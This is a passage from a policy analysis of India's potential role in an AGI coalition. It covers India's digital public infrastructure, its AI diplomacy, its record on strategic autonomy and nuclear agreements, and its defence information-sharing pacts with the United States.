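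India's market would be much harder to replace. Forethought's plan relies on cutting off uncooperative countries from AI-related trade, and this would hurt China far less if 1.4 billion Indians could still buy Chinese models. American companies already sell to India without a treaty, so membership would add little to their access. But they cannot on their own get the Indian government to commit to keeping a rival project out of India's market and data centres. A coalition might reasonably offer more for that commitment than for anything India could build or fund, but it is close to the kind of promise that a nonaligned country avoids.

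## Does India offer the Global South its own model of technology governance?

India has built its own model of digital identity and payments, and dozens of countries have adopted parts of it or signed agreements to learn from it. It has no comparable model for advanced AI. This matters because India's standing in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) would help an AGI coalition only if those countries accept that India speaks for them on AI.

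### How the India Stack works

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many organisations use under public rules. India's version, the India Stack, has three main layers. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds. The third layer lets people consent to one institution sharing their records with another.

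Suppose a tailor in Pune wants to borrow Rs 50,000 (about $540) for a sewing machine. She enters her Aadhaar number in a lender's app, and the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, sends a code to her phone. Once she enters the code, UIDAI gives the lender her name, address and photograph.

The lender then asks for a year of her bank statements through an account aggregator, a company licensed by the central bank to carry financial data. The request lists the records the lender wants, the purpose and how long the lender may keep them. If she agrees, her bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them. The lender can then see what her customers have paid her over UPI, which is useful evidence of income for someone with no payslip or credit history.

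If the lender approves the loan, it pays the money into her bank account. She buys the machine by scanning the seller's QR code and entering a PIN. Her payment app passes the request to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which tells her bank to debit her account and the seller's bank to credit his. She can set up monthly UPI payments to repay the loan.

PIB, the government's press office, reports in *India’s Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026) that India has issued more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers and that the system handled about 27 billion identity checks in the 2025 financial year, or 74 million a day. UPI handled 824 million payments a day in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of the year, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, with an average payment of about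 $14, according to central bank data in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

### Who owns the system, and who builds on it?

The Indian state owns only part of the India Stack, even though the system is called public. UIDAI, a government agency, holds the identity database, but NPCI is a non-profit company owned by banks, and the account aggregators are private firms. The system is public mainly because its rules let any qualified company connect to it.

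Private companies, many of them foreign, provide nearly everything the tailor sees, including the payment app and the loan. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay have together handled around four-fifths of UPI payments in recent years. NPCI announced a 30% cap on each app's market share in 2020 but has repeatedly postponed the deadline. India has kept control of the network while letting American companies win most of the customers.

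In the United States, private companies own more of the network itself. Visa and Mastercard run the main card systems and set many of the fees, and people often prove who they are online with a Google or Apple account. India's UPI is free for users and most shops, and the Indian government subsidizes banks for part of the cost.

China's system is harder to classify. Alibaba and Tencent built its two main payment networks as closed private systems, and the central bank did not make them send their payments through a common clearing house until 2018. The state has since added a digital currency and a national internet identity. India's approach differs from both mainly in timing, because it set up the shared network before any company had captured the market. A country where one or two companies already dominate payments would find this harder to copy.

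### Has Aadhaar shut people out or exposed them?

Aadhaar can deny people food or money when a fingerprint scan fails, a connection drops or an official has entered the wrong number. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured this in a randomised experiment covering 15 million people on subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. Requiring a fingerprint did not by itself reduce theft, and people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. When the state later used the fingerprint records to decide how much grain each shop should get, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount genuine recipients received.

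Defenders can point to an earlier experiment by the same economists in Andhra Pradesh. Biometric cards there made welfare payments faster and less corrupt without reducing access. The cards did not use Aadhaar, but the technology was similar. The results probably differed mainly because Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card. A biometric check seems to do much less harm when officials have another way to pay people who fail it.

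The Indian government also argues that direct payments save money by removing fake and duplicate recipients. PIB puts the savings at more than Rs 4.31 trillion (about $46 billion) between 2015 and March 2024. That total is hard to interpret because wrongly removing genuine recipients also saves the government money.

Privacy was the main issue in court. In 2017, in a case that began as a challenge to Aadhaar, nine judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously recognised a constitutional right to privacy. The next year a panel of five upheld Aadhaar by four to one but limited its mandatory use. The government could require it for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts, mobile phones or school admissions. The judges also struck down a provision letting private companies demand it. Parliament amended the law in 2019 to let banks and telephone companies accept Aadhaar from customers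 who offer it voluntarily.

The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, considered the whole scheme unconstitutional, partly because it could let the state profile its citizens. The majority replied that UIDAI collects little information and does not record why someone's identity is being checked. This is a fair defence of UIDAI's own database, but a weaker answer to the risk that other departments store the same ID number in their own records and then combine those records. India's 2023 data protection law offers limited protection against this because it lets the government exempt its own agencies.

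Aadhaar has also had leaks. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid Rs 500 for access to names and addresses from the system. UIDAI replied that nobody had breached the biometric data.

*Taking Forward Digital Public Infrastructure for the Global South* (Danish, 2025), a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, concludes that each country needs its own rules to build trust and protect rights. A government that copies India's technology does not also get its courts, so a system like Aadhaar could do more harm in a country with weak courts than it has in India.

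### How much of it do other countries use?

India's export record looks very different depending on whether one counts agreements or users:

| Export | Agreed or planned | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on DPI | Agreements with 24 countries by February 2026 | The agreements mostly cover shared knowledge, so their number says little about use |
| MOSIP, identity software | 15 countries with pilots, finished or under way | 14 countries at some stage of a national rollout, with 161 million people registered across all systems |
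| UPI | An agreement with Trinidad and Tobago, and talks with Zimbabwe in October 2026 | 11 countries, with 1.49 million cross-border payments in the 2026 financial year |
| G20 proposals of 2023 | A fund and technical help for poorer countries | An online repository of designs |

MOSIP is the most successful of these. It is free, open-source software that a government can adapt to run its own identity system, and a small team in India built it with funding from the Gates Foundation. According to the project's own figures in MOSIP (2025), more than 90% of residents of the Philippines have registered, and Uganda has moved 20 million records to the new system. But the countries listed under "national rollout" are at very different stages. Nigeria was still transferring the records of over 124 million people at the end of 2025, and work in Burkina Faso had only just begun.

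Indian diplomacy doesn't seem to explain most of MOSIP's adoption. Only two of the 14 countries with national rollouts, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, are among the 24 that have signed DPI agreements with India. The others presumably chose MOSIP because it was free and they could run it themselves. Its success earns India goodwill but little leverage, since a country that has installed open-source software doesn't need India's permission to keep using it.

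UPI has spread more slowly. *The UPI Gambit* (Singh, 2026) reports that cross-border payments nearly doubled in a year but were still less than 0.01% of the total. At its November 2026 rate, UPI handles as many payments in under three minutes as it handled across borders in all of the 2026 financial year. In most of the 11 countries where UPI is described as "operational", Indian visitors can use it in some shops, while local people use other systems.

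A few links go further. IANS's *UPI-NPI linkage goes live for real-time cross border payments in Nepal* (2026) describes transfers between individuals in India and Nepal, at first through a limited number of banks. Other governments want the technology for their own domestic payments. Open Magazine's *Trinidad and Tobago Set to Become First Caribbean Nation* (2026) reports that Trinidad and Tobago has signed an agreement to use it but has not yet launched a system. Zimbabwe hoped to finish its licensing talks by the end of October, according to IANS's *Zimbabwe may use India's UPI stack to transform African payments system* (2026).

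India had its clearest diplomatic success in 2023, when it chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The members welcomed a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure (DPI), which gave a largely Indian idea international recognition. Fortune India reported that they also welcomed India's DPI repository but only "took note" of the One Future Alliance, India's proposal to bring money and technical help to poorer countries. Taking note of a proposal doesn't commit anyone to supporting it, so India got more agreement on the idea of DPI than on paying for it.

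### Does the model carry over to AI?

Parts of India's approach offer a model. India has a public collection of datasets for AI developers, a translation service for Indian languages and subsidised chips through the IndiaAI Mission. Each lets many users share something that would be expensive to obtain alone. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that the president of Nasscom, speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, cited India's shared chips as an approach that other developing countries could use. He also warned that these countries' data are often scattered among departments and of poor quality. India's experience of connecting government databases could help with this.

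Training a frontier model is unlike building UPI, which needed modest computing equipment and a standard that banks would follow. India's central bank licenses those banks, so it could press them to join, and each bank that joined made the network more useful to the rest. A frontier model needs huge numbers of foreign chips and can fall behind within months. No Indian regulator has similar power over the companies that make frontier models.

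Openness is another problem, because much of DPI's appeal comes from publishing designs that any country can copy, whereas an AGI coalition would try to keep its model weights secret. At the same summit session, Mozilla's chief technology officer proposed building AI the way programmers built Linux, the free operating system, with a common core that each country adapts. Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British policy institute, gave the example of a Southeast Asian language model that combines open-source models with local training. This approach works well for translation or public services, but it would be far more dangerous for AGI, because nobody can recall published weights if they turn out to help people build weapons.

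India's model might be more useful one level up, between citizens and whichever AI model they choose. For example, an Indian rule could require any AI assistant, whoever built it, to get the user's consent before reading a tax document or making a payment. In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay announced a similar arrangement, a pilot for UPI payments inside ChatGPT.

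Such a layer would suit a coalition that offered India access to models without a share of the weights, because India could keep identity and payment records under its own rules. It would also make suppliers easier to replace. IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026) summarises an article by the analyst Tuhu Nugraha, who describes the freedom to combine and change suppliers as a form of strategic autonomy. But this freedom offers little protection if Washington cuts off all American models at once, because India would then need an adequate model from elsewhere, which common standards can't provide.

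### Do developing countries follow India on AI?

The AI Impact Summit is the best evidence of India's ability to bring countries together. It was the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. Earlier summits had concentrated more on frontier risks and safety research, while India's declaration dealt mostly with access, skills and economic growth. Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, along with the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris.

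The declaration was also easy to sign. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that it had no concrete commitments. For instance, the signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, but the charter is voluntary and the declaration assigns it no money or computing power, so signing gave poor countries no right to use any chips.

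The declaration's list of endorsers gives only modest support to the claim that India leads the Global South. It includes 12 African countries and 36 European ones, but not South Africa or Nigeria, two of Africa's largest economies. Ten of the 24 countries that have DPI agreements with India did not endorse it either, including Malaysia and Jamaica. Some small states may not have sent anyone with authority to sign. Even so, India cannot cite the declaration as a mandate from developing countries when so many of them did not endorse it.

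Some critics supported India's agenda. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, welcomed the attention to poorer countries but found no way to track the promises and too little on human rights. Civil society groups held sessions at the summit but could not attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. For these critics, the lasting image was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. India was seeking closer ties with Washington as well as the Global South, and it joined the American-led Pax Silica during the summit.

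### What did India achieve as chair of BRICS?

India had another chance to lead in 2026 as chair of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The members often disagree, and in May a meeting of foreign ministers in New Delhi ended with a statement from the chair instead of a joint one because of differences over conflict in the Middle East. India had a diplomatic success in September. After talks over the positions of Iran and the United Arab Emirates, both countries agreed to a joint declaration by the leaders, as Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports.

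India also used the year to promote DPI. In August an Indian minister urged BRICS members to cooperate on open systems that can work together, according to CADE's *India calls for stronger BRICS cooperation on digital infrastructure*. The September declaration welcomed work on a BRICS repository and pilot projects, IANS reports. The leaders also agreed that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and development, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a statement broad enough for almost any government to accept.

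BRICS also had a position on AI before India took the chair. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS leaders called digital sovereignty and the right to development central to governing AI. That September, at a meeting India chaired, their foreign ministers said global AI governance should take place under the United Nations (SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025)). India has mostly kept this position and added DPI to it.

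China is a serious competitor for the same role. The BRICS foreign ministers congratulated India on its AI summit at their May meeting but also acknowledged China's AI conference in Shanghai, as The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports. After the February summit, Brazil launched a network with India to apply DPI to climate and development, according to COP30. In July, it signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Brazil seems to take what is useful from both countries, much as India does with the great powers.

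Developing countries seek India's advice in areas where it has expertise. UNDP (2026) reports that officials from Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Zambia and the African Union spent two weeks in India in 2026 studying its digital systems. But letting India negotiate for them over AGI would be a much larger step than learning from it how to run an identity system.

Joining an American-led coalition could also damage the standing that makes India attractive to it. At the September summit, Modi warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (quoted in Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). Many BRICS members would probably consider the trade exclusions in Forethought's plan an example of such weaponisation. India would also have to explain why it had joined a closed group after calling for AI governance under the UN.

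India would have a better answer if it won more for countries outside the coalition than Forethought's draft offers them. It could make its membership conditional on cheaper access for poor countries, or on a promise not to cut off their hospitals and schools in a political dispute. Such terms would give other developing countries a practical reason to support India's membership, even though they never chose India to represent them.

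## What does strategic autonomy let India sign?

Strategic autonomy lets India make serious commitments while staying out of alliances. India has signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, a nuclear agreement with the United States, and a fusion treaty that includes the United States, Russia and China. As a working rule, it accepts duties on a defined subject when it can choose which of its own facilities they cover, and it will promise to consult a partner or to refrain from harming one. It will not promise to fight for a partner, accept limits on its weapons programmes, or let a foreign government decide whom else it deals with.

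No Indian government has published this rule. It is an inference from what India has signed and refused since 1947, and some cases fit it badly.

### How did nonalignment become strategic autonomy?

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, described nonalignment in a radio broadcast in September 1946, before the country was independent. He proposed to "keep away from the power politics of groups", which he blamed for past wars. The journalist Suhasini Haidar recalls the speech in NatStrat's *India's Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a collection of essays by Indian diplomats and analysts. Shyam Saran, a former head of India's foreign service, writes in the same collection that Indians also chose nonalignment because, after a long struggle against British rule, they did not want to become a "junior ally" of either superpower.

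India relaxed the policy when it was in danger. After China defeated it in a border war in 1962, India looked to the United States for military help. In 1971 it was heading for war with Pakistan, which had close ties to both Washington and Beijing. The Tribune recounts that the United States warned India against military action and encouraged China to act if India intervened. That August, India signed a 20-year treaty with the Soviet Union.

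The *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971) between India and the Soviet Union, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, fell well short of an alliance. If either country was attacked or threatened, the two would consult immediately and take "appropriate effective measures", which obliged neither to fight. Each promised not to join a military alliance against the other or help a third country at war with it. The Soviet Union also declared its respect for India's nonalignment. The treaty still limited India, which could not have joined an American alliance against Moscow while it lasted. But India had no plans to join one, and it urgently needed the protection it got in return. In 1993 India and Russia replaced the treaty with one that had no such security clauses.

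Saran dates the term "strategic autonomy" to late 2005 or early 2006, when he used it to assure a visiting American delegation that closer ties with Washington would not limit India's other choices. He defines it as a state's ability to take "relatively autonomous decisions" on matters of vital interest. Because the decisions need only be "relatively" autonomous, a government can give way on lesser matters. Haidar notes, for example, that Narendra Modi's government stopped buying oil from Iran and Venezuela under American pressure.

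Modi has changed the style of the policy more than its content. He has skipped every summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, and in 2016 he told the US Congress that India and the United States had overcome the "hesitations of history". His foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, often speaks of "multi-alignment", which means working closely with several powers instead of keeping its distance from all of them. But at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Jaishankar still called India "very much wedded to strategic autonomy" and said the idea had support across the political spectrum, according to S&P Global's *India says it is diversifying oil sources to bolster energy security* (2026). In September he said in New York that Washington was now doing what people used to criticise India for, "with a great deal of gusto" (IANS, *By juggling multitude of international relations*, 2026).

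The best-known critic, Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, complains that India builds a partnership with the United States while also joining groups that include anti-American states, as Izuyama summarises in *India's Multi-Alignment*. Tellis expects India to stay much weaker than China for decades, so he thinks it harms its own interests by trying to dilute American power. Gurumurthy makes a related criticism from inside India in *India's Foreign Policy*, arguing that balancing several partners does not give a country the capacity to shape events.

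India's defenders reply that an alliance might not deliver the help it promised. *Non-Alignment 2.0*, a 2012 report by a group of prominent Indians, considered an alliance with the United States against China and rejected it as premature. Izuyama recounts the reasons: Washington might improve relations with Beijing at India's expense, hold back when China threatened India, or be "too demanding" about India's other friendships. Tellis's argument shows that India needs help with China, but not that a treaty would make American help dependable. The critics have become less persuasive on that point now that America's existing allies also doubt that they can depend on American help.

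### How did India get a nuclear deal without joining the nuclear treaty?

The civil nuclear agreement with the United States is the fullest test of the rule, because India wanted something it could get only if other countries changed their laws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, all of which tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has always called the treaty discriminatory. In response to the test, Washington created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries with common rules, and later stopped its own nuclear exports to India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for American legislators, describes how India got out of this isolation between 2005 and 2012.

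The nuclear deal began on 18 July 2005 with the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005). Bush agreed to ask Congress and other supplier countries to change their rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and tighten its export controls.

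Each government then told its own public that it had not conceded the main point. The Arms Control Association reports that an American official said the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, and that Singh assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme. Both claims were accurate. The plan was to exempt India from a rule without changing its legal status, which let each side avoid a fight over principle.

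The next step was to decide which nuclear facilities were civilian. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, Singh's predecessor, warned that separating civilian from military facilities would be very difficult (Outlook India's *Statement by the former Prime Minister on the Joint Statement*). His concern was reasonable, because India's weapons work had grown out of its power research. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) describes the weapons work as part of a "larger undifferentiated programme".

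The government got around this by listing the facilities it would open to inspectors. It offered 14 of the 22 power reactors that were running or under construction, in phases up to 2014. By the Congressional Research Service's count, six of these were already under inspection, so eight were new. The plan would raise the inspected share of India's thermal reactor capacity from 19% to 65%. India excluded the other eight reactors and its breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use. It also excluded any plant inside a larger strategic site, even if that plant did no strategic work. The plan called the selection "solely an Indian determination", and ministers told Parliament that they wanted no restrictions on the breeders.

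India also wanted protection against another fuel cut-off. The United States agreed to support a reserve of fuel that could last the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would call together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore the supply. In its agreement with the IAEA, India reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel ran out. It never defined these measures, which the head of its atomic energy commission described as "unspecified sovereign actions".

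In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the legal obstacles once he certified that India had met a list of conditions. The two governments settled the text of their agreement in July 2007, but it then stalled in Delhi.

An Indian government can sign international agreements without a vote in parliament, but it needs a majority there to stay in office. Singh's majority depended on communist and other left-wing parties, which thought the deal made India subordinate to Washington. In November 2007 they let him open talks with the IAEA on the understanding that he would bring the result to a joint committee, but he never did. On 9 July 2008 the IAEA sent the resulting draft to its governing board at India's request, and four left-wing parties withdrew their support.

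Singh's government survived a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256. A defeat would almost certainly have ended the nuclear deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indian government survives no-confidence vote*. *Manmohan govt wins trust vote, N-deal can move on* (Katyal and Tandon, 2008) quotes Singh's complaint that the left had wanted "a veto over every single step of negotiations". The vote looked so close that the authorities temporarily released four members of parliament from jail to vote. Opposition members waved bundles of cash that they said the government had offered them as bribes. The main opposition party, the BJP, had favoured such an agreement until it saw an advantage in attacking it, and it kept the agreement after winning power in 2014.

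After the vote, the foreign approvals came quickly. The IAEA's board agreed to the inspections by consensus on 1 August, although they did not take legal effect until May 2009 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009). In September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. Several members wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another bomb, but the final text only noted India's voluntary halt to testing. That week a spokesman for India's ruling party said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its interests required. New Zealand declared that a test would void the exemption, but the group could cut off supplies only by consensus.

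The US House of Representatives then approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. It took effect on 6 December 2008, almost three years and five months after the joint statement.

### Who gained from the nuclear deal?

India got fuel and a choice of suppliers. By 2012 France had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, Kazakhstan was supplying more, and Russia was building two reactors at Kudankulam in the south. American companies got very little. In 2010 India passed a law that made suppliers as well as operators liable for accidents, and two years later no American company had begun nuclear trade with India. Parliament didn't remove most of this obstacle until December 2025. No American company has yet built a reactor in India under the agreement.

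Washington had other reasons to make the deal, above all a wish for a strong partner in Asia as China grew, and it did get a closer relationship. But after its negotiators spent three years changing the rules for India, an ordinary Indian law kept American companies out. American negotiators in a future AI deal may therefore insist on receiving their benefits earlier.

India also learned that an exemption does not protect against later rule changes. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must belong to the NPT, which ruled India out again. India had no vote because it was outside the group, and China has blocked its application to join since 2016. An AGI coalition could likewise change its rules to exclude a country that had a special arrangement instead of a vote.

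India did join three similar groups, according to its Ministry of External Affairs' *Plurilateral Groupings* (2024): the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. All three coordinate export controls through lists of dangerous goods, but each government decides on its own licences. Russia belongs to the first two. Strategic autonomy evidently allows India to restrict exports of a technology, but these memberships don't show that it allows India to cut off a named country, as Forethought's plan might require.

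### What kinds of joint project does India join?

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, comes closest to the terms India likes. India had been shut out of the project, and Bush's promise in 2005 to consult the other partners helped it get in. It is now one of seven full members, with the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Each member provides about 9% of the construction, except the EU, which pays much more as host. India contributes mostly by making parts, including the steel vessel, about 30 metres high, that encloses the reactor. In return, it can use the technology generated by the whole project, but only for peaceful purposes.

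When India joined ITER, it accepted a binding treaty, a long financial commitment and limits on how it uses shared knowledge. It had the same formal standing as the United States, its rivals and friends sat on the same council, and the treaty did not cover its weapons. Fusion was also decades from commercial use, so members had little to lose by sharing. AGI is generally expected to reach the market sooner, so ITER is a good guide to the terms India would ask for but not to those Washington would offer.

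In 2005 India and the EU initialled an agreement for India to take part in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, with a reported Indian contribution of about €300 million. India lost interest within a couple of years. Its officials reportedly worried about access to the encrypted signal meant for government use, and about China's role in the project. A civilian signal would have been enough for ships and phones, but India also wanted navigation that no foreign government could switch off in a war. It obtained access to Russia's military signal and built its own regional system, NavIC. NavIC has had repeated clock failures, and by mid-2025 only four of its satellites could provide positioning, about the minimum for a usable service.

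India took longer over the Artemis Accords, American principles for exploring the Moon that cover matters such as sharing data, helping astronauts in distress and extracting resources. The United States launched them in 2020 and India signed in June 2023. The accords are not legally binding and do not stop signatories from working with Russia or China. Two years after signing, an Indian air force pilot flew to the International Space Station on a private American mission, in a seat India paid for. India could presumably have bought the seat without signing, but signing required little of India and improved relations with NASA.

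India has the same preference in military matters. In 2023 it became a full member of the Combined Maritime Forces, an American-led naval partnership in which each country decides what to contribute. Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative, also fits this preference because its declaration is non-binding. India's World calls India the initiative's first developing country and its first member that is not a US treaty ally. The second claim is too strong, because Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have no mutual defence treaty with Washington either. Izuyama reports that Jaishankar prefers such club-like groups to treaties.

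### Why did India walk away from trade pacts?

Domestic interests can keep India out of an agreement even when strategic autonomy would permit it. India spent about seven years negotiating the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact among 15 Asian and Pacific countries, including China. It left in November 2019, shortly before the others finished, and Modi said his conscience would not let him join. India feared a surge of Chinese goods and wanted stronger safeguards against one, and its dairy farmers feared competition from New Zealand.

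In 2022 India joined three of the four parts of the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, covering supply chains, clean energy and measures against corruption. It was the only one of the 14 countries to stay out of the fourth part, on trade. That part did not involve tariff cuts, so India had little to gain in exports and was wary of possible commitments on labour, the environment and digital trade.

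India still makes some binding promises, such as the full trade agreement it signed with Britain in 2025. It seems more willing to do so when it can bargain with one partner at a time and protect the groups that matter at home. An AGI coalition with a single treaty for everyone would therefore suit India badly. Dividing the treaty into optional parts would help, although India would probably choose access to models and decline the trade restrictions.

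### Did past denials make India self-reliant?

Indians who distrust foreign technology have good reasons, and they tend to cite the same few episodes:

| Technology | What happened | India's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel and reactors | The United States and other suppliers cut India off after its 1974 test | A standard 220-megawatt reactor, with 12 built by 2006 |
| Supercomputers | In 1987 Washington refused to let a leading Indian institute buy a powerful Cray, but sold India a weaker one for weather forecasting | PARAM 8000, finished in 1991 |
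| Cryogenic rocket engines | In 1993, under American pressure, Russia cancelled the transfer of the technology, but still sold finished engines | An Indian engine that first flew successfully in 2014 |

These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen at very low temperatures and help rockets lift heavy satellites. Washington said the technology could help India build missiles. Many Indian engineers doubted this, because such an engine takes far too long to fuel for a missile that must launch quickly. They concluded that a supplier may cancel a sale for reasons the buyer thinks are false, and that a signed contract with a third country gives no protection. The sudden loss of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 closely resembled that experience.

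Technology denial produced some successes. India's space agency now builds its own cryogenic engines, and one of them helped to launch the spacecraft that landed near the Moon's south pole in 2023. But the agency took 20 years to build its first working engine. The PARAM supercomputer was quicker to build because its designers linked many ordinary British processors together. Its successors still depend on foreign chips. AIRAWAT, the best-known Indian AI supercomputer, ranked 75th in the world in 2023 and runs on Nvidia chips.

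The nuclear record is weaker. India's 2006 separation plan reported that its 15 reactors had a total capacity of 3.04 gigawatts and produced only 2.8% of the country's electricity. China had more than twice that capacity from nine reactors. Money and management account for some of the difference, but the ban on foreign fuel and large foreign reactors clearly hurt. Singh risked his government to end India's nuclear isolation, which he would not have done if it had worked well.

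People who tell these stories also tend to leave out the failures. India began work on its own fighter engine in the 1980s and still buys engines from the American company General Electric. Its successes came in technologies that changed slowly. The rocket engine it wanted in 1993 was still useful in 2014, but matching a 2026 frontier model in 2046, or even in 2030, would be worth very little.

### Would the pattern hold for AI?

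If the pattern holds, India would sign up for access to models, joint research, inspection of data centres it chose itself, and controls on listed technologies. It would refuse to cut off Russia or cap its military AI, and it would resent privileges reserved for founders, much as it resents the privileges the NPT gives the five nuclear powers. Several of these objections concern central parts of Forethought's plan. AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that would make another special exemption harder to negotiate.

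Speed is one constraint on what India can sign. If India and the United States began negotiating an AI agreement now and took as long as they did over the nuclear agreement, they would finish in May 2030. At the current pace of AI research, the terms would be out of date long before they were ratified. India can move faster on nonbinding documents, and it signed the Pax Silica declaration ten weeks after the launch. It will therefore probably get vague promises early, but firm ones too late to be useful.

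Separating civilian from military AI would also be much harder than separating civilian from military reactors. A reactor stays in one place and inspectors can weigh its fuel, but the same AI model can translate court records and plan troop movements, and someone could run a copy in a data centre that inspectors never see. V.K. Saraswat, a former head of India's defence research organisation, warns in NatStrat's collection against relying on foreign algorithms for satellite images, border control and decisions in battle, and wants India to develop its military AI at home. A coalition might let India exempt a few military data centres from inspection, as it exempted eight reactors in 2006. But those reactors could only add to an arsenal that everyone already knew about, whereas an uninspected data centre could be used to train a dangerous new model. Washington would therefore have far less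 reason to let India decide alone which data centres count as military.

India would also bargain from a weaker position than it did in 2005. It had already tested nuclear weapons by then, so the United States was mostly deciding whether to recognise a capability that India would keep either way. India has no frontier AI model, so this time it would be asking for something it lacks, and Saraswat himself observes that early leads in AI tend to reinforce themselves. His answer is "selective autonomy", in which India builds its own systems for the most sensitive uses and relies on partners for the rest. Ashok Malik, a former adviser in the foreign ministry, goes further in the same collection. He thinks that India's best partners in AI and chips are American, and that India should open its markets to the United States if that protects those ties from politics.

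The fuel reserve may be the most useful idea to borrow from the nuclear deal. India could ask for a stored copy of a recent model that it could run if the United States cut off access. It might use the copy under joint control, or only for hospitals, banks and other civilian services. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the stored model would need regular updates from the same supplier whose cutoff India was guarding against.

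## What can India and the United States share under their defence agreements?

India and the United States can share military secrets, supplies, encrypted communications and maps under four agreements they signed between 2002 and 2020. An AGI project could copy some of the rules, but the agreements apply only to military material, so they would not yet let India guard a frontier model that a private company trained for civilian use.

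Officials call these agreements "foundational" because American law makes them a condition of close military cooperation. *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (Rosen and Jackson, 2017) explains that an American commander who gives a foreign force fuel or map data without legal authority may be committing a crime, even if both sides benefit. A government that receives American weapons must also promise not to pass them on, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and to protect them about as well as the United States does.

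### How do they protect each other's military secrets?

The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which the two governments signed in January 2002 after 15 years of talks, sets the basic rules for sharing military secrets. If India is thinking of buying an American radar and asks for its secret performance figures, the United States may refuse. If it agrees, the figures go to the Indian government, which must protect them as carefully as the United States does and get permission before showing them to anyone else. India must also report any actual or suspected leak and let American security experts visit to discuss its precautions. The United States has the same duties toward Indian secrets, according to the terms in Outlook India's *Open Sesame?*.

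India seems to have accepted these terms in roughly their standard form. GSOMIA is the usual American name for such agreements, which Singapore and South Africa also have. India later insisted on its own names and terms for the logistics and communications agreements.

The 2002 agreement let American firms share classified information with India's state-owned arms makers but not with private ones (Rediff, 2021). Washington wanted the private companies to accept security rules first. Business Standard's *US wants security pact for sharing technology with India's private sector* reports that a Pentagon official showed a New Delhi audience photographs as evidence that China had stolen designs for advanced American fighters and drones.

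In December 2019 the two governments added an Industrial Security Annex, which lets American companies bidding for large Indian contracts work with private Indian firms, according to Defense News' *India, US sign intel-sharing agreement amid tension with neighboring China* (2020). Officials were still refining their security procedures almost two years later, during five days in New Delhi, as Shukla reports in *India, US to set up joint working group on defence industrial security*.

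### What did India change in the other agreements?

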